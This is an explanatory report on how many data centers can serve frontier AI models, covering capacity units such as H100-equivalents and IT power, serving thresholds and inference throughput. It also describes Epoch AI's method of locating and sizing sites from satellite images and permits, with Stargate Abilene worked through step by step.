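# How many facilities can serve frontier AI models, and who owns them

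## What an AI data center is and how its capacity is measured

An AI data center is a building, or a group of nearby buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Accelerators, which are chips built for the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks, do most of the calculating. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon designs Trainium, and the Chinese company Huawei designs Ascend. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or actions. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time.

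A frontier model in high demand needs thousands of AI chips in specialized data centers, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Where these data centers are and who owns them matters in several policy debates. US export controls restrict which accelerators Chinese firms may buy, and counting Chinese sites is one way to check what the controls achieve. Ownership matters for competition policy, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has found that a few very large companies own most of the hardware while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. National dependence is another concern, and *AI Sovereignty* (2026) used Epoch's site data to compare American and Chinese capacity. If each running copy of an advanced system needs a lot of hardware, the supply of hardware also limits how many copies can work at once and where. Ord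 (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that heavy computing needs at deployment would reduce the impact of the first human-level models.

### From the chip to the cloud region

Accelerators sit in servers, computers that also hold ordinary processors, memory and network hardware. Nvidia lists servers with four or eight of its H100 GPUs, the chip that the industry now uses as a standard for comparison. Servers are mounted in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in a data center without AI commonly draws about 10.

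Air alone can't easily remove that much heat, so most modern AI sites pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, transfer the heat to water, and release it outdoors through evaporative towers or banks of fans. This large outdoor equipment is one reason outsiders can find these buildings in satellite images. Power comes through a substation and often also from gas turbines on site, with batteries and diesel generators as backup.

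A cluster is a set of accelerators networked to work as one system, and one site can hold several. Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which SpaceX acquired. The site started in October 2025 with a cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and later added a second cluster of 110,000 GB300s, according to company filings cited on Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page. A building is a different unit from a cluster. Epoch estimates that the first building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, holds about 50,000 GPUs, which would fill roughly 700 racks of 72 GPUs each.

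Chip counts can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a module with two GPUs, but Epoch AI has found that industry sources who refer to 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Reading such a figure as a count of modules will usually double the estimate of a site's GPUs.

Cloud companies also use a unit called the region, which is of little use for counting sites. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, builds each region from at least three physically separate "availability zones", each with one or more data centers, according to its *Global infrastructure* page. An AWS region therefore contains at least three data centers and possibly many more. AWS says that other providers often call a single data center a region. A map of cloud regions also doesn't show whether any of a region's data centers contain large numbers of accelerators.

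### One site or eight

The term "data center" can mean anything from a closet in an office to a group of warehouses. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* notes that some analysts count only centers that fill a whole building, and that the largest facilities occupy groups of buildings. Any total therefore depends on which definition it uses.

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other that run hardware specialized for AI and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Epoch sets no hard limit on the distance between buildings, but its rule of thumb is less than 10 kilometers. The buildings do not have to share a network. Epoch applies a stricter rule in its separate database of GPU clusters, where each cluster must be on a continuous campus without significant physical separation.

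Researchers compile academic inventories of data centers from scattered public records and must decide which records describe the same place. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) linked records by operator, site and location and merged those that belonged to one campus. They class "a facility or consolidated campus" as AI-oriented if public evidence shows AI hardware, AI workloads or a building made for them, or if its recorded power, cooling and rack density resemble those of facilities with such evidence. Under the second criterion, a building can qualify even if nobody has documented an accelerator there. Mixed-use facilities also qualify, so some of an AI-oriented facility's power capacity may serve other work. Epoch's method is stricter about what a facility is used for, though it defines a single place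 more loosely.

The two approaches give the same count for Abilene. The campus has eight buildings, each with about 103 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers, and both Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* page and Xie and colleagues treat them as one data center. Xie and colleagues list it under Crusoe, the company that built it, while Epoch names Oracle as the owner of the chips. The difference between counting campuses and counting buildings is larger at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for Anthropic. Sherwood News, drawing on a New York Times report, described the project as 30 huge data centers on one site. Epoch counts it as one data center, with 18 buildings operating in October 2026 and 14 more planned.

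Neither definition settles every boundary. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* overview, Microsoft has partnered with Crusoe on a 900 MW project next to the Abilene campus. The chip owners differ, which suggests two sites. But if Crusoe operates both, they could count as one under Epoch's wording, because a shared operator is enough. The overview treats the Microsoft project as separate. That seems sensible for a question about who can serve models, but another compiler could fairly count the two as one site.

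### Computing power in H100-equivalents

Sites differ so much in size that a bare count says little about capacity, and accelerators differ so much in speed that a count of chips is not much better. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of H100 GPUs that would match a site's theoretical peak speed:

H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

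The divisor is the H100's peak dense 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion operations per second. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers in the calculation, and using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. "Dense" means that the chip performs every operation, without sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists the speed with sparsity, 3,958 trillion, with a footnote that the speed without it is half that. For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed.

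Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100e. Epoch estimates that the 110,000 GB200s in the first cluster at Colossus 2 equal 278,000 H100e, or about 2.5 each. Amazon's Trainium2 is less powerful than an H100. In October 2025 the head of AWS said about 500,000 were running in Indiana, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* page estimated the capacity of the buildings then in operation at 300,000 H100e, or roughly 0.6 per chip. New Carlisle therefore had more than four times as many chips as the first Colossus 2 cluster but nearly the same capacity in H100e.

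### What H100e leaves out

Epoch acknowledges that its measure suits training better than inference. The reason lies in how a language model handles a request, which *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides into two phases. During prefill, the accelerators process the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. During decode, they generate the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chips must again read the relevant weights from memory, along with the key-value cache (stored intermediate results from the conversation so far). The arithmetic units are therefore idle for most of the decode phase while they wait for data.

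Under the roofline model, a standard rule, a chip's attainable speed is the smaller of two quantities: its peak speed, and its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read memory) multiplied by the number of operations it performs on each byte it reads. An H100 has a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs about 590 operations per byte to reach its 8-bit peak. Decoding for one user takes about two operations per byte, a multiplication and an addition for each one-byte weight, so the chip runs at well under 1 percent of the speed that the H100e figure represents.

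Operators recover much of the loss by batching, which means serving many users each time the chip reads the weights. By the same simple arithmetic, a batch of about 300 would be enough. But the chip must also read a separate cache for each user at every step, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this keeps the attention part of decoding limited by bandwidth at any batch size. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which models hardware performance from first principles, tested the extreme case of a small model and a single user. Ten percent more memory bandwidth cut the delay per token by 8.8 percent, while ten percent more peak computing speed had no effect. A busy commercial service would fall somewhere between that case and prefill, which is limited by computing speed.

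Memory size matters too, because the model has to fit. The same work considers a model with 70 billion weights, about 140 gigabytes, that must produce a token every 50 milliseconds. Reading all the weights in that time requires 2,800 gigabytes per second. An H100 is fast enough, but its 80 gigabytes of memory cannot hold the weights. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and could just hold them, leaving almost no room for the cache. For much larger frontier models, *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) concludes that a buyer needs several GPUs for memory alone, however few users there are.

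When a model spans several chips, the chips must exchange small messages for every token, so delay on the links between them also limits speed. Ma and Patterson argue that for these messages, low delay matters more than high bandwidth. H100e does not account for the links.

The H200 shows roughly how large the error can be. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* page, it has the same 8-bit speed as the H100 but 76 percent more memory and 43 percent more bandwidth. Because the speeds match, each H200 counts as exactly one H100e, yet NVIDIA reports inference up to 1.9 times faster on a 70-billion-weight model. That is a vendor's best case, since the H200 handled 32 requests at a time in the test and the H100 only eight, but the extra memory is what lets the H200 handle more requests at once. Two sites with equal H100e could therefore differ by roughly a factor of two in how many users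 they can serve. The unit remains in use mainly because anyone can look up peak speed on a data sheet, whereas serving speed depends on the model, the software and the length of the conversations.

### Power, and converting between the units

Many capacity figures are given in megawatts because outsiders can often estimate a site's electricity supply before they know which chips are inside. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment. Total facility power also includes cooling, losses in the power supply, lighting and other loads. The ratio of total to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. PUE usually describes average consumption over time, but for a site's capacity Epoch uses a "peak PUE", the ratio of maximum total power to maximum IT power. Its default is 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. The 99 sites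 in its database have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of total power, a ratio of 1.3. Actual consumption typically averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because equipment idles and needs maintenance.

IT power and total facility power are easy to confuse. Abilene has 824 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI puts total facility power at about 147 MW for each of its eight buildings, or nearly 1,200 MW in all. A headline about a 1.2-gigawatt campus and a table entry of 824 MW can therefore describe the same site at the same time. Some company figures cover only the servers. The SpaceX filing gave 210 MW for the first cluster at Colossus 2. Epoch interprets this as server power and multiplied it by 1.14 to include other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power.

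The date of a capacity estimate matters as much as the boundary it uses. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Within a month, Epoch had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and reversed the order. The table uses the later figures for both sites, and takes its figures for a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page.

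| Site | Accelerators | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | about 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | about 790 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | about 480 |

A megawatt in Memphis thus supports about two and a half times as much peak computing as a megawatt at Horinger. Most of the difference presumably comes from the chips, but part of it comes from Epoch's method, which scaled Horinger's computing power down to match a report that only about 76 percent of the racks in the area are occupied. If the 170 MW is what the buildings could draw when full, Horinger's ratio of computing power to megawatts would be nearer 630 with every rack in use. The choice of unit can also change how American sites rank. New Carlisle has more IT power than Abilene but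 about a fifth less computing power.

No single ratio of H100e to megawatts fits every facility, but 1,000 H100e per megawatt is a reasonable first estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states might verify international AI agreements, estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100e draws roughly 10 MW. At the ratios in the table, 10,000 H100e would need about 8 MW of IT power with the chips in Memphis, 13 MW with those in Indiana and 21 MW with those at Horinger.

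## How much hardware is enough to serve a frontier model

The hardware a facility needs to host a frontier model depends on whether it holds a single working copy for a laboratory's own staff, runs a public service with millions of users, or carries a noticeable share of the traffic of a company the size of OpenAI. The largest of these jobs takes thousands of times as much hardware as the smallest, so a count of facilities means little without a threshold. The table gives three thresholds. Its last column uses Nvidia's B300 and GB300, which share a processor design but come in linked groups of eight and 72, respectively.

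| Threshold | Computing power at one site | Rough equivalent in Nvidia hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Single copy | about 20 to 180 H100e | one 8-GPU B300 server, up to one 72-GPU GB300 rack |
| Service | 10,000 H100e | 56 GB300 racks |
| Major site | 100,000 H100e | 560 GB300 racks |

The single-copy range follows from the size of current models. The other two thresholds are round numbers that don't match any natural break in the data, but we can estimate how many people a site of each size could serve.

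How much hardware is enough depends heavily on how long people will wait. In November 2026 the industry body MLCommons published results for a Vera Rubin NVL72 system, Nvidia's newest 72-GPU rack. With 1,536 requests at once, it produced a total of about 49,000 tokens per second. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) points out that each user then received only 32 tokens per second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests at once, each user received 161 tokens per second, and nine in ten requests waited less than 0.2 seconds for their first token.

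Engineers deal with this by setting delay targets first, then measuring goodput, the number of requests per second that a system completes within all of those targets. The testing firm Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule to agents, models that carry out long tasks by calling tools and reading the results. Its benchmark replays real coding sessions, finds the largest number of agents that a system can run at acceptable speed, and divides that number by the measured power. Outsiders have no such measurements for whole sites, so the thresholds have to use H100e, despite that unit's faults.

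### One copy

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is the number of weights times the bytes per weight, so a trillion weights at 4 bits (half a byte) each take 500 gigabytes. The table lists four open-weight models from 2026, meaning models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. The sizes come from NVIDIA for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, from SemiAnalysis for GLM 5.3, and from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) for Kimi K2.6.

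| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware in published tests or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 744 billion | 372 GB | GB300 rack system |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | GB200 and GB300 racks (modeled) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | one 8-GPU B300 server; GB300 rack system |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 8-GPU H200 servers; GB300 rack system |

The best-documented small setup comes from a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, which Nexithon Technologies describes. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on one server with eight B300 GPUs, for eight hours per configuration, with 512 active sessions drawn from real coding work. The server has about 2,300 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the weights fit easily at 4 bits. But when it kept context only in GPU memory, just 44 percent of successful requests got a first token within five seconds, and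 60 percent of the prefill work was spent reprocessing text from earlier in the session. After WEKA and Nebius added a shared tier of flash storage for old context, the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds rose to 97 percent, and output per GPU-hour rose 3.7 times. One server can therefore serve a very large model to several hundred demanding sessions, but it needs good storage and software.

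A rack does much more, and Epoch AI has worked out why for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200s. Suppose each of B simultaneous users sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives an answer of 1,000. Reading the weights from memory takes about 0.87 milliseconds per token however many users there are, or 869 milliseconds over a whole answer, and reading each user's cache adds about half a millisecond. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. As in the roofline model, the slower of the two sets the pace:

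time for a batch ≈ the larger of (869 + 0.5B) and 1.5B milliseconds

Batching lets one rack serve up to about 870 users at once, with each extra user slowing the others only a little. Beyond that, the rack's total output stops growing and extra users only slow the others down. Epoch then included a method that lets the model check several guessed tokens at once, and calibrated the result against 111 real test runs. Its final estimate is about 400,000 output tokens per second for one rack.

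The hardware needed for closed models is harder to estimate, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, and Epoch acknowledges that it knows little about their architecture. The memory of a GB300 rack, 20,700 gigabytes, still allows a rough bound. A closed model ten times the size of Kimi K3 would take 14,000 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it would fit in one rack with room left for users' conversations. At 8 bits it would need two racks. Unless the closed models are larger still, a few hundred H100e is enough for one copy of any current model. The practical obstacle is getting the weights, which the developers share only with selected cloud partners.

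### From a copy to a service

OpenAI's fleet is the best real case for judging how much hardware a service needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half of its computing in 2025 went to inference, and it had around one billion users.

1.74 million H100e × 0.5 = 0.87 million H100e for inference

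1 billion users ÷ 0.87 million H100e ≈ 1,150 users per H100e

At that ratio, a site with 10,000 H100e serves about 11 million users. The ends of Epoch's interval give 9 million and 16 million.

The fleet estimate starts from OpenAI's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the model assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, then divides the added power by the power each type of chip needs. The weakest step is interpreting the 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch gives a 90 percent chance of being IT power. If it is total facility power, the fleet would be a little over 1 million H100e, and 10,000 H100e would serve nearly twice as many users. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million H100e, which is somewhat reassuring.

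The step from the fleet to users is rougher. It applies a split for all of 2025 to the year-end fleet, which had roughly quadrupled in twelve months. "Users" covers everyone from someone who asks one question a week to a programmer who uses the model all day. Inference also includes business customers' traffic, and some of the billion users presumably get answers from models smaller than OpenAI's best. Epoch thinks the 1.9 gigawatts probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those chips may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, and if some of the billion users depended on them, the figure of 11 million could be as low as 8 million.

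Hardware throughput suggests that 11 million users is a cautious estimate for ordinary chat. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, roughly 8.5 million H100e, could produce 20 billion tokens per second running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts. At that rate, a site with 10,000 H100e could produce about 24 million tokens per second. If each user gets 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed Epoch assumed, that is enough to answer about 670,000 users at once, or 6 percent of the 11 million. It seems unlikely that so many would be waiting for an answer at the same time. However, OpenAI's actual fleet included many older chips, and it had to handle longer prompts and keep spare capacity for busy hours.

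Agents change the result much more than any of these corrections do. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, Nvidia, 2026) cites an analysis by the model marketplace OpenRouter in which agent workloads use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. If compute rose in line with tokens and every user moved from chat to agents, the site could serve about 760,000 users instead of 11 million. If only a tenth of them moved, the average user would need 2.4 times as much compute, and the site could serve a little under 5 million. Both figures probably exaggerate the drop, because OpenAI's users in 2025 were already doing some agent work.

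The type of work is also changing in a way that token counts don't show. SemiAnalysis's benchmark AgentX replays sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. Its median request has about 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026). In Epoch's model, lengthening the prompt from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 cuts the world's output from 20 billion tokens per second to 500 million, a factor of 40. With the longer prompt, a site with 10,000 H100e could keep only about 17,000 agents writing at once. That figure is probably too low for a well-run service, because Epoch's calculation assumes that the chips process the entire prompt for every request. An agent's prompt mostly repeats what it sent a moment earlier, and SemiAnalysis notes that in AgentX most of each request comes from the cache.

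The choice of model matters about as much. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026) estimates that hardware produced over the following two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of the day, or billions on cheaper ones. An operator that accepts a weaker model can therefore serve perhaps ten times as many agents from the same building, but it would no longer be serving a frontier model.

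Ten thousand H100e is therefore enough to run a chat service for a medium-sized country, or to serve far fewer heavy agent users. A stricter or looser threshold would also be defensible. A site with 1,000 H100e could still serve about a million people at OpenAI's ratio, which many companies would consider a large service.

At the same ratio, 100,000 H100e could serve about 115 million users. A site of that size would equal more than a tenth of OpenAI's estimated inference capacity in December 2025, so losing one would seriously affect even the largest developer. Such a site usually needs 100 MW or more. Huawei's Horinger site has 170 MW but falls short of 100,000 H100e, though it would reach that level if all its racks were full.

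### Hard cases

A university cluster of 1,000 H100s would fill 125 servers, each with 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Kimi K2.6 fits in one server at 4 bits and Kimi K3 needs three, so the university could run about 40 copies of Kimi K3 at once. The cluster is well above the single-copy threshold but only a tenth of the service threshold. The gap is wider in practice, because the cluster could serve about a million users only if the researchers gave up every chip.

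Even a single GB300 rack counts as able to host a frontier-scale model. It has about 180 H100e, and its servers draw about 140 kilowatts. At OpenAI's ratio, it would serve some 200,000 chat users. Any data center that can power and cool one rack could run any of the open models in the table above. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold enough GB200s and GB300s to fill about 48,000 racks. Most of these are in large groups, but nobody knows how many separate sites hold the rest. The number of facilities that could hold one copy of a frontier-scale model is therefore large but unknown, and a count is probably feasible only for the higher thresholds.

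A site that bought its accelerators five years ago probably has Nvidia A100s, which perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 32 percent of an H100's rate. The table shows what it would take to provide 10,000 H100e with each generation of chip. The power figures use Epoch AI's estimates of server power per GPU, plus its allowance of 14 percent for other computing equipment.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips for 10,000 H100e | IT power for 10,000 H100e |
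|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | about 32,000 | 29 MW |
| H100 | 1 | 10,000 | 15 MW |
| GB200 | 2.5 | about 4,000 | 8 MW |
| GB300 | 2.5 | about 4,000 | 9 MW |

A site with 10,000 A100s, a big installation in 2021, has only about 3,200 H100e and fails the service threshold. H100e slightly understates the site's ability to serve models, because the larger version of the A100 has as much memory as an H100 and about 60 percent of the bandwidth, and decoding depends on those more than on arithmetic. However, the A100 cannot calculate directly in the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that many newer models use. The site could still host copies of a large open model, but its owner might not want to, since it would pay for more than three times as much electricity per H100e as a competitor with GB300s.

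The last case is a service split over several buildings. Five buildings with 2,500 H100e each pass as a single site with 12,500 H100e if they share a campus and an operator, but all five fail if they are in different cities, even though the company can serve almost the same number of people. Splitting does little harm to inference because each copy of the model runs inside one rack or a small group of servers, and the copies don't need to exchange data. Distance matters for long conversations, but an operator can keep each one in a single city. SemiAnalysis explains that an agent's next request should go to the machines that already hold its cached context, since otherwise the operator must move the cache or recompute it.

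A site threshold is a poor test of whether a company can offer a service, because the company can split the service across several sites. OpenAI spreads its work over data centers that belong to Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. A smaller company could serve 11 million chat users from ten sites of 1,000 H100e each, and a count of sites that meet the service threshold would miss all ten.

### Why the thresholds move

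Newer chips serve more people for the same H100e. The earlier comparison suggested a gap of up to a factor of two between the H200 and the H100, but the gap across generations is much wider. Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to measure this gap. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes how the index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The index keeps the workload fixed and expresses each chip's capacity in GB300 equivalents.

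On the agent workloads that Epoch modeled, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, according to Nexithon Technologies, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Ten thousand H100s and 4,000 GB300s therefore both count as 10,000 H100e toward the service threshold, but the GB300s could run about ten times as many agents. The difference should be smaller for short chats because they put less strain on memory.

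The links between chips account for some of the gain. The index rates a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack at 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server. The measured effect can be larger. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test in which Nvidia's B200 served DeepSeek R1 4.4 times faster in a 72-GPU rack than in an eight-GPU server. Software can matter even more. Between February and May 2026, three changes to an open-source program raised the speed of AMD's MI355X on one model from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on the same hardware. This nineteenfold increase mostly reflects how badly the earlier software suited the chip, but it also means that a site's capacity can rise severalfold without any visible change to the building.

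Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with Epoch's data on chip sales to estimate growth across the world's stock of chips. Capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. On average, each H100e could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A threshold of 10,000 H100e would have had to fall to about 5,700 to represent the same amount of service.

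Nvidia reports larger gains for its next generation, Vera Rubin, which it says delivers up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a more than tenfold gain over the previous generation in the MLPerf Endpoints benchmark. Both figures come from Nvidia, which chose the conditions, and older racks do worst at high speeds per user. Even with a much smaller gain, a 10 MW site with Vera Rubin racks could do work that now requires a far larger site.

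Models are also growing, which raises the thresholds. In May 2026 Epoch rated Kimi K2.6, with 1 trillion weights, as the most capable open model. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion. Larger models widen the gap between old and new hardware. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 rack delivers up to 15 times the output per megawatt of eight-GPU H200 servers on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3. Memory is a likely reason. Eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes, which is enough for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits but too little for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has to run across at least two servers, and the links between servers are slower than those inside them.

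The memory needed to serve a model also grows with the number and length of conversations. On Epoch's figures for Kimi K2.6, the cache for a conversation of 142,000 tokens takes about 5 gigabytes, so 100 such conversations need as much memory as the model itself. As agents take on longer tasks, these caches take up more of each site's memory.

Growth in demand may be the strongest of these pressures. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while token use was growing about tenfold. This growth in use comes from both new users and heavier use by existing ones, and Epoch's data do not separate the two. If heavier use accounts for most of it, a site that stays at 10,000 H100e will serve fewer people each year, even as better software raises its output.

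## Counting the largest sites from satellite images and permits

Sites that meet the major-site threshold are large enough to recognize in satellite images. The most detailed public count of them is the AI data centers database from Epoch AI. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) described the first version, which covered 13 sites, all in the United States. By the end of November 2026, the database covered 99 sites, most of them in the United States. For each site, Epoch estimates when the buildings started running, how much power their computers can use, and how many H100e that power supports.

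### Finding a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch usually learns about a site from company announcements, news stories, social media, other databases or its own older list of GPU clusters, and then looks for it in satellite images. If a report names only a county, researchers search images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of cleared land there, with buildings that matched Amazon's in Indiana. They find some sites by accident. While looking for one part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they also found an AWS site and a Microsoft site.

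From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse except for three kinds of equipment. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof. Backup diesel generators form a row along one side. The nearby substation usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables in the United States. In China, substations are often inside buildings with only the cables showing, which makes them harder to spot.

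Free Sentinel-2 satellite images are too coarse to show a fan, but they are taken often enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. To count fans, Epoch buys commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

Permits supply much of what images can't show. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the generators' number and capacity. It may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site at peak load, so the generators' total capacity gives a second estimate of the site's power. This estimate is becoming less reliable because more of the largest sites now install backup capacity far below their peak load. Permits also describe plans, which companies change, and many local governments inside and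 outside the United States don't put permits online.

### From fans to H100e

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment limits how much power the computers can draw. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The site's IT power then follows:

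IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the equipment also removes. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE gives total facility power. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in the building's permit, 144,480 gallons per minute, corresponds to about 212 MW under the industry's standard conversion.

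When Epoch knows which chips a site has, it can skip the fans:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Epoch trusts this formula more, but companies seldom disclose their chip counts. Epoch therefore usually estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for the server and other equipment. It then converts that number to H100e.

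Working backward from power to computing capacity requires knowing the type of chip, which is often a guess too. Epoch infers the type from what the owner was buying, assuming that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7, and for a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200. The H100e figure for a typical site is therefore uncertain because both the power and the type of chip are estimates.

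### Stargate Abilene, step by step

The evidence for Abilene is much better than for most sites because Crusoe disclosed the IT power and number of GPUs in each building. Epoch AI reported 50,000 GPUs per building in its survey of the Stargate sites, but its dataset uses 50,400, each with 2.527 times the peak speed of an H100.

50,400 GPUs × 2.527 ≈ 127,400 H100e per building

8 buildings × 127,400 ≈ 1,019,000 H100e

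Epoch AI compared six estimates of total facility power, some reported directly and others calculated with its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, or about 1.1 to 1.5 GW for the whole campus, and Epoch judged 147 MW per building the most trustworthy. The site's two substations have capacities of 200 MW and 1 GW, which is consistent with the lower part of the campus range. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data center projects, examined permit documents that show another 360 MW of gas turbines on site.

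The opening dates are less certain than the power. Epoch AI estimated that Building 1 opened in late September 2025, when Crusoe announced that the first phase was live and a satellite image showed rows of parked cars beside a finished building. For Buildings 3 and 4, Epoch had only an April 22, 2026 post in which Oracle said that 200 MW was running, which matches the first two buildings alone. Epoch allowed another month and estimated an opening date of May 23. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that Buildings 3 and 4 were still not online in June.

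Oracle said in September that it had delivered six buildings at Abilene with 618 MW, which confirms Buildings 5 and 6. Nobody has confirmed Buildings 7 and 8, and their 206 MW, a quarter of the site's listed capacity, depends on Epoch's comparison of images. Epoch reasoned that Building 8 looked in late March as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and that Building 3 took seven months from then to open, which puts Building 8's opening in early November. But Epoch's timeline has Building 3 opening in late May, eight months after the September image, which would move Building 8 to late November.

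### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI finds that an estimate of IT power has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 140 MW probably has between 100 and 196 MW. Errors of this size are large enough to change the ranking of the largest sites. Colossus 2, listed at 1,246 MW, could have 890 MW, while New Carlisle, listed at 1,037 MW, could have 1,450 MW.

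The evidence behind the factor of 1.4 is encouraging but thin. Based on product specifications alone, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same unit can run under different conditions. Epoch has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was nearly exact in both. Where Epoch had another reference value, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. But Epoch had tuned the model on that reference data, so errors could be larger for a new type of site. Unless Epoch has made the same mistake at many sites, the total for all sites should be more accurate than a typical single estimate, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

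The largest known mistake came from misidentifying the type of cooling. Epoch mistook the fans of air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* page now lists the first building at 369 MW, about a quarter of that estimate.

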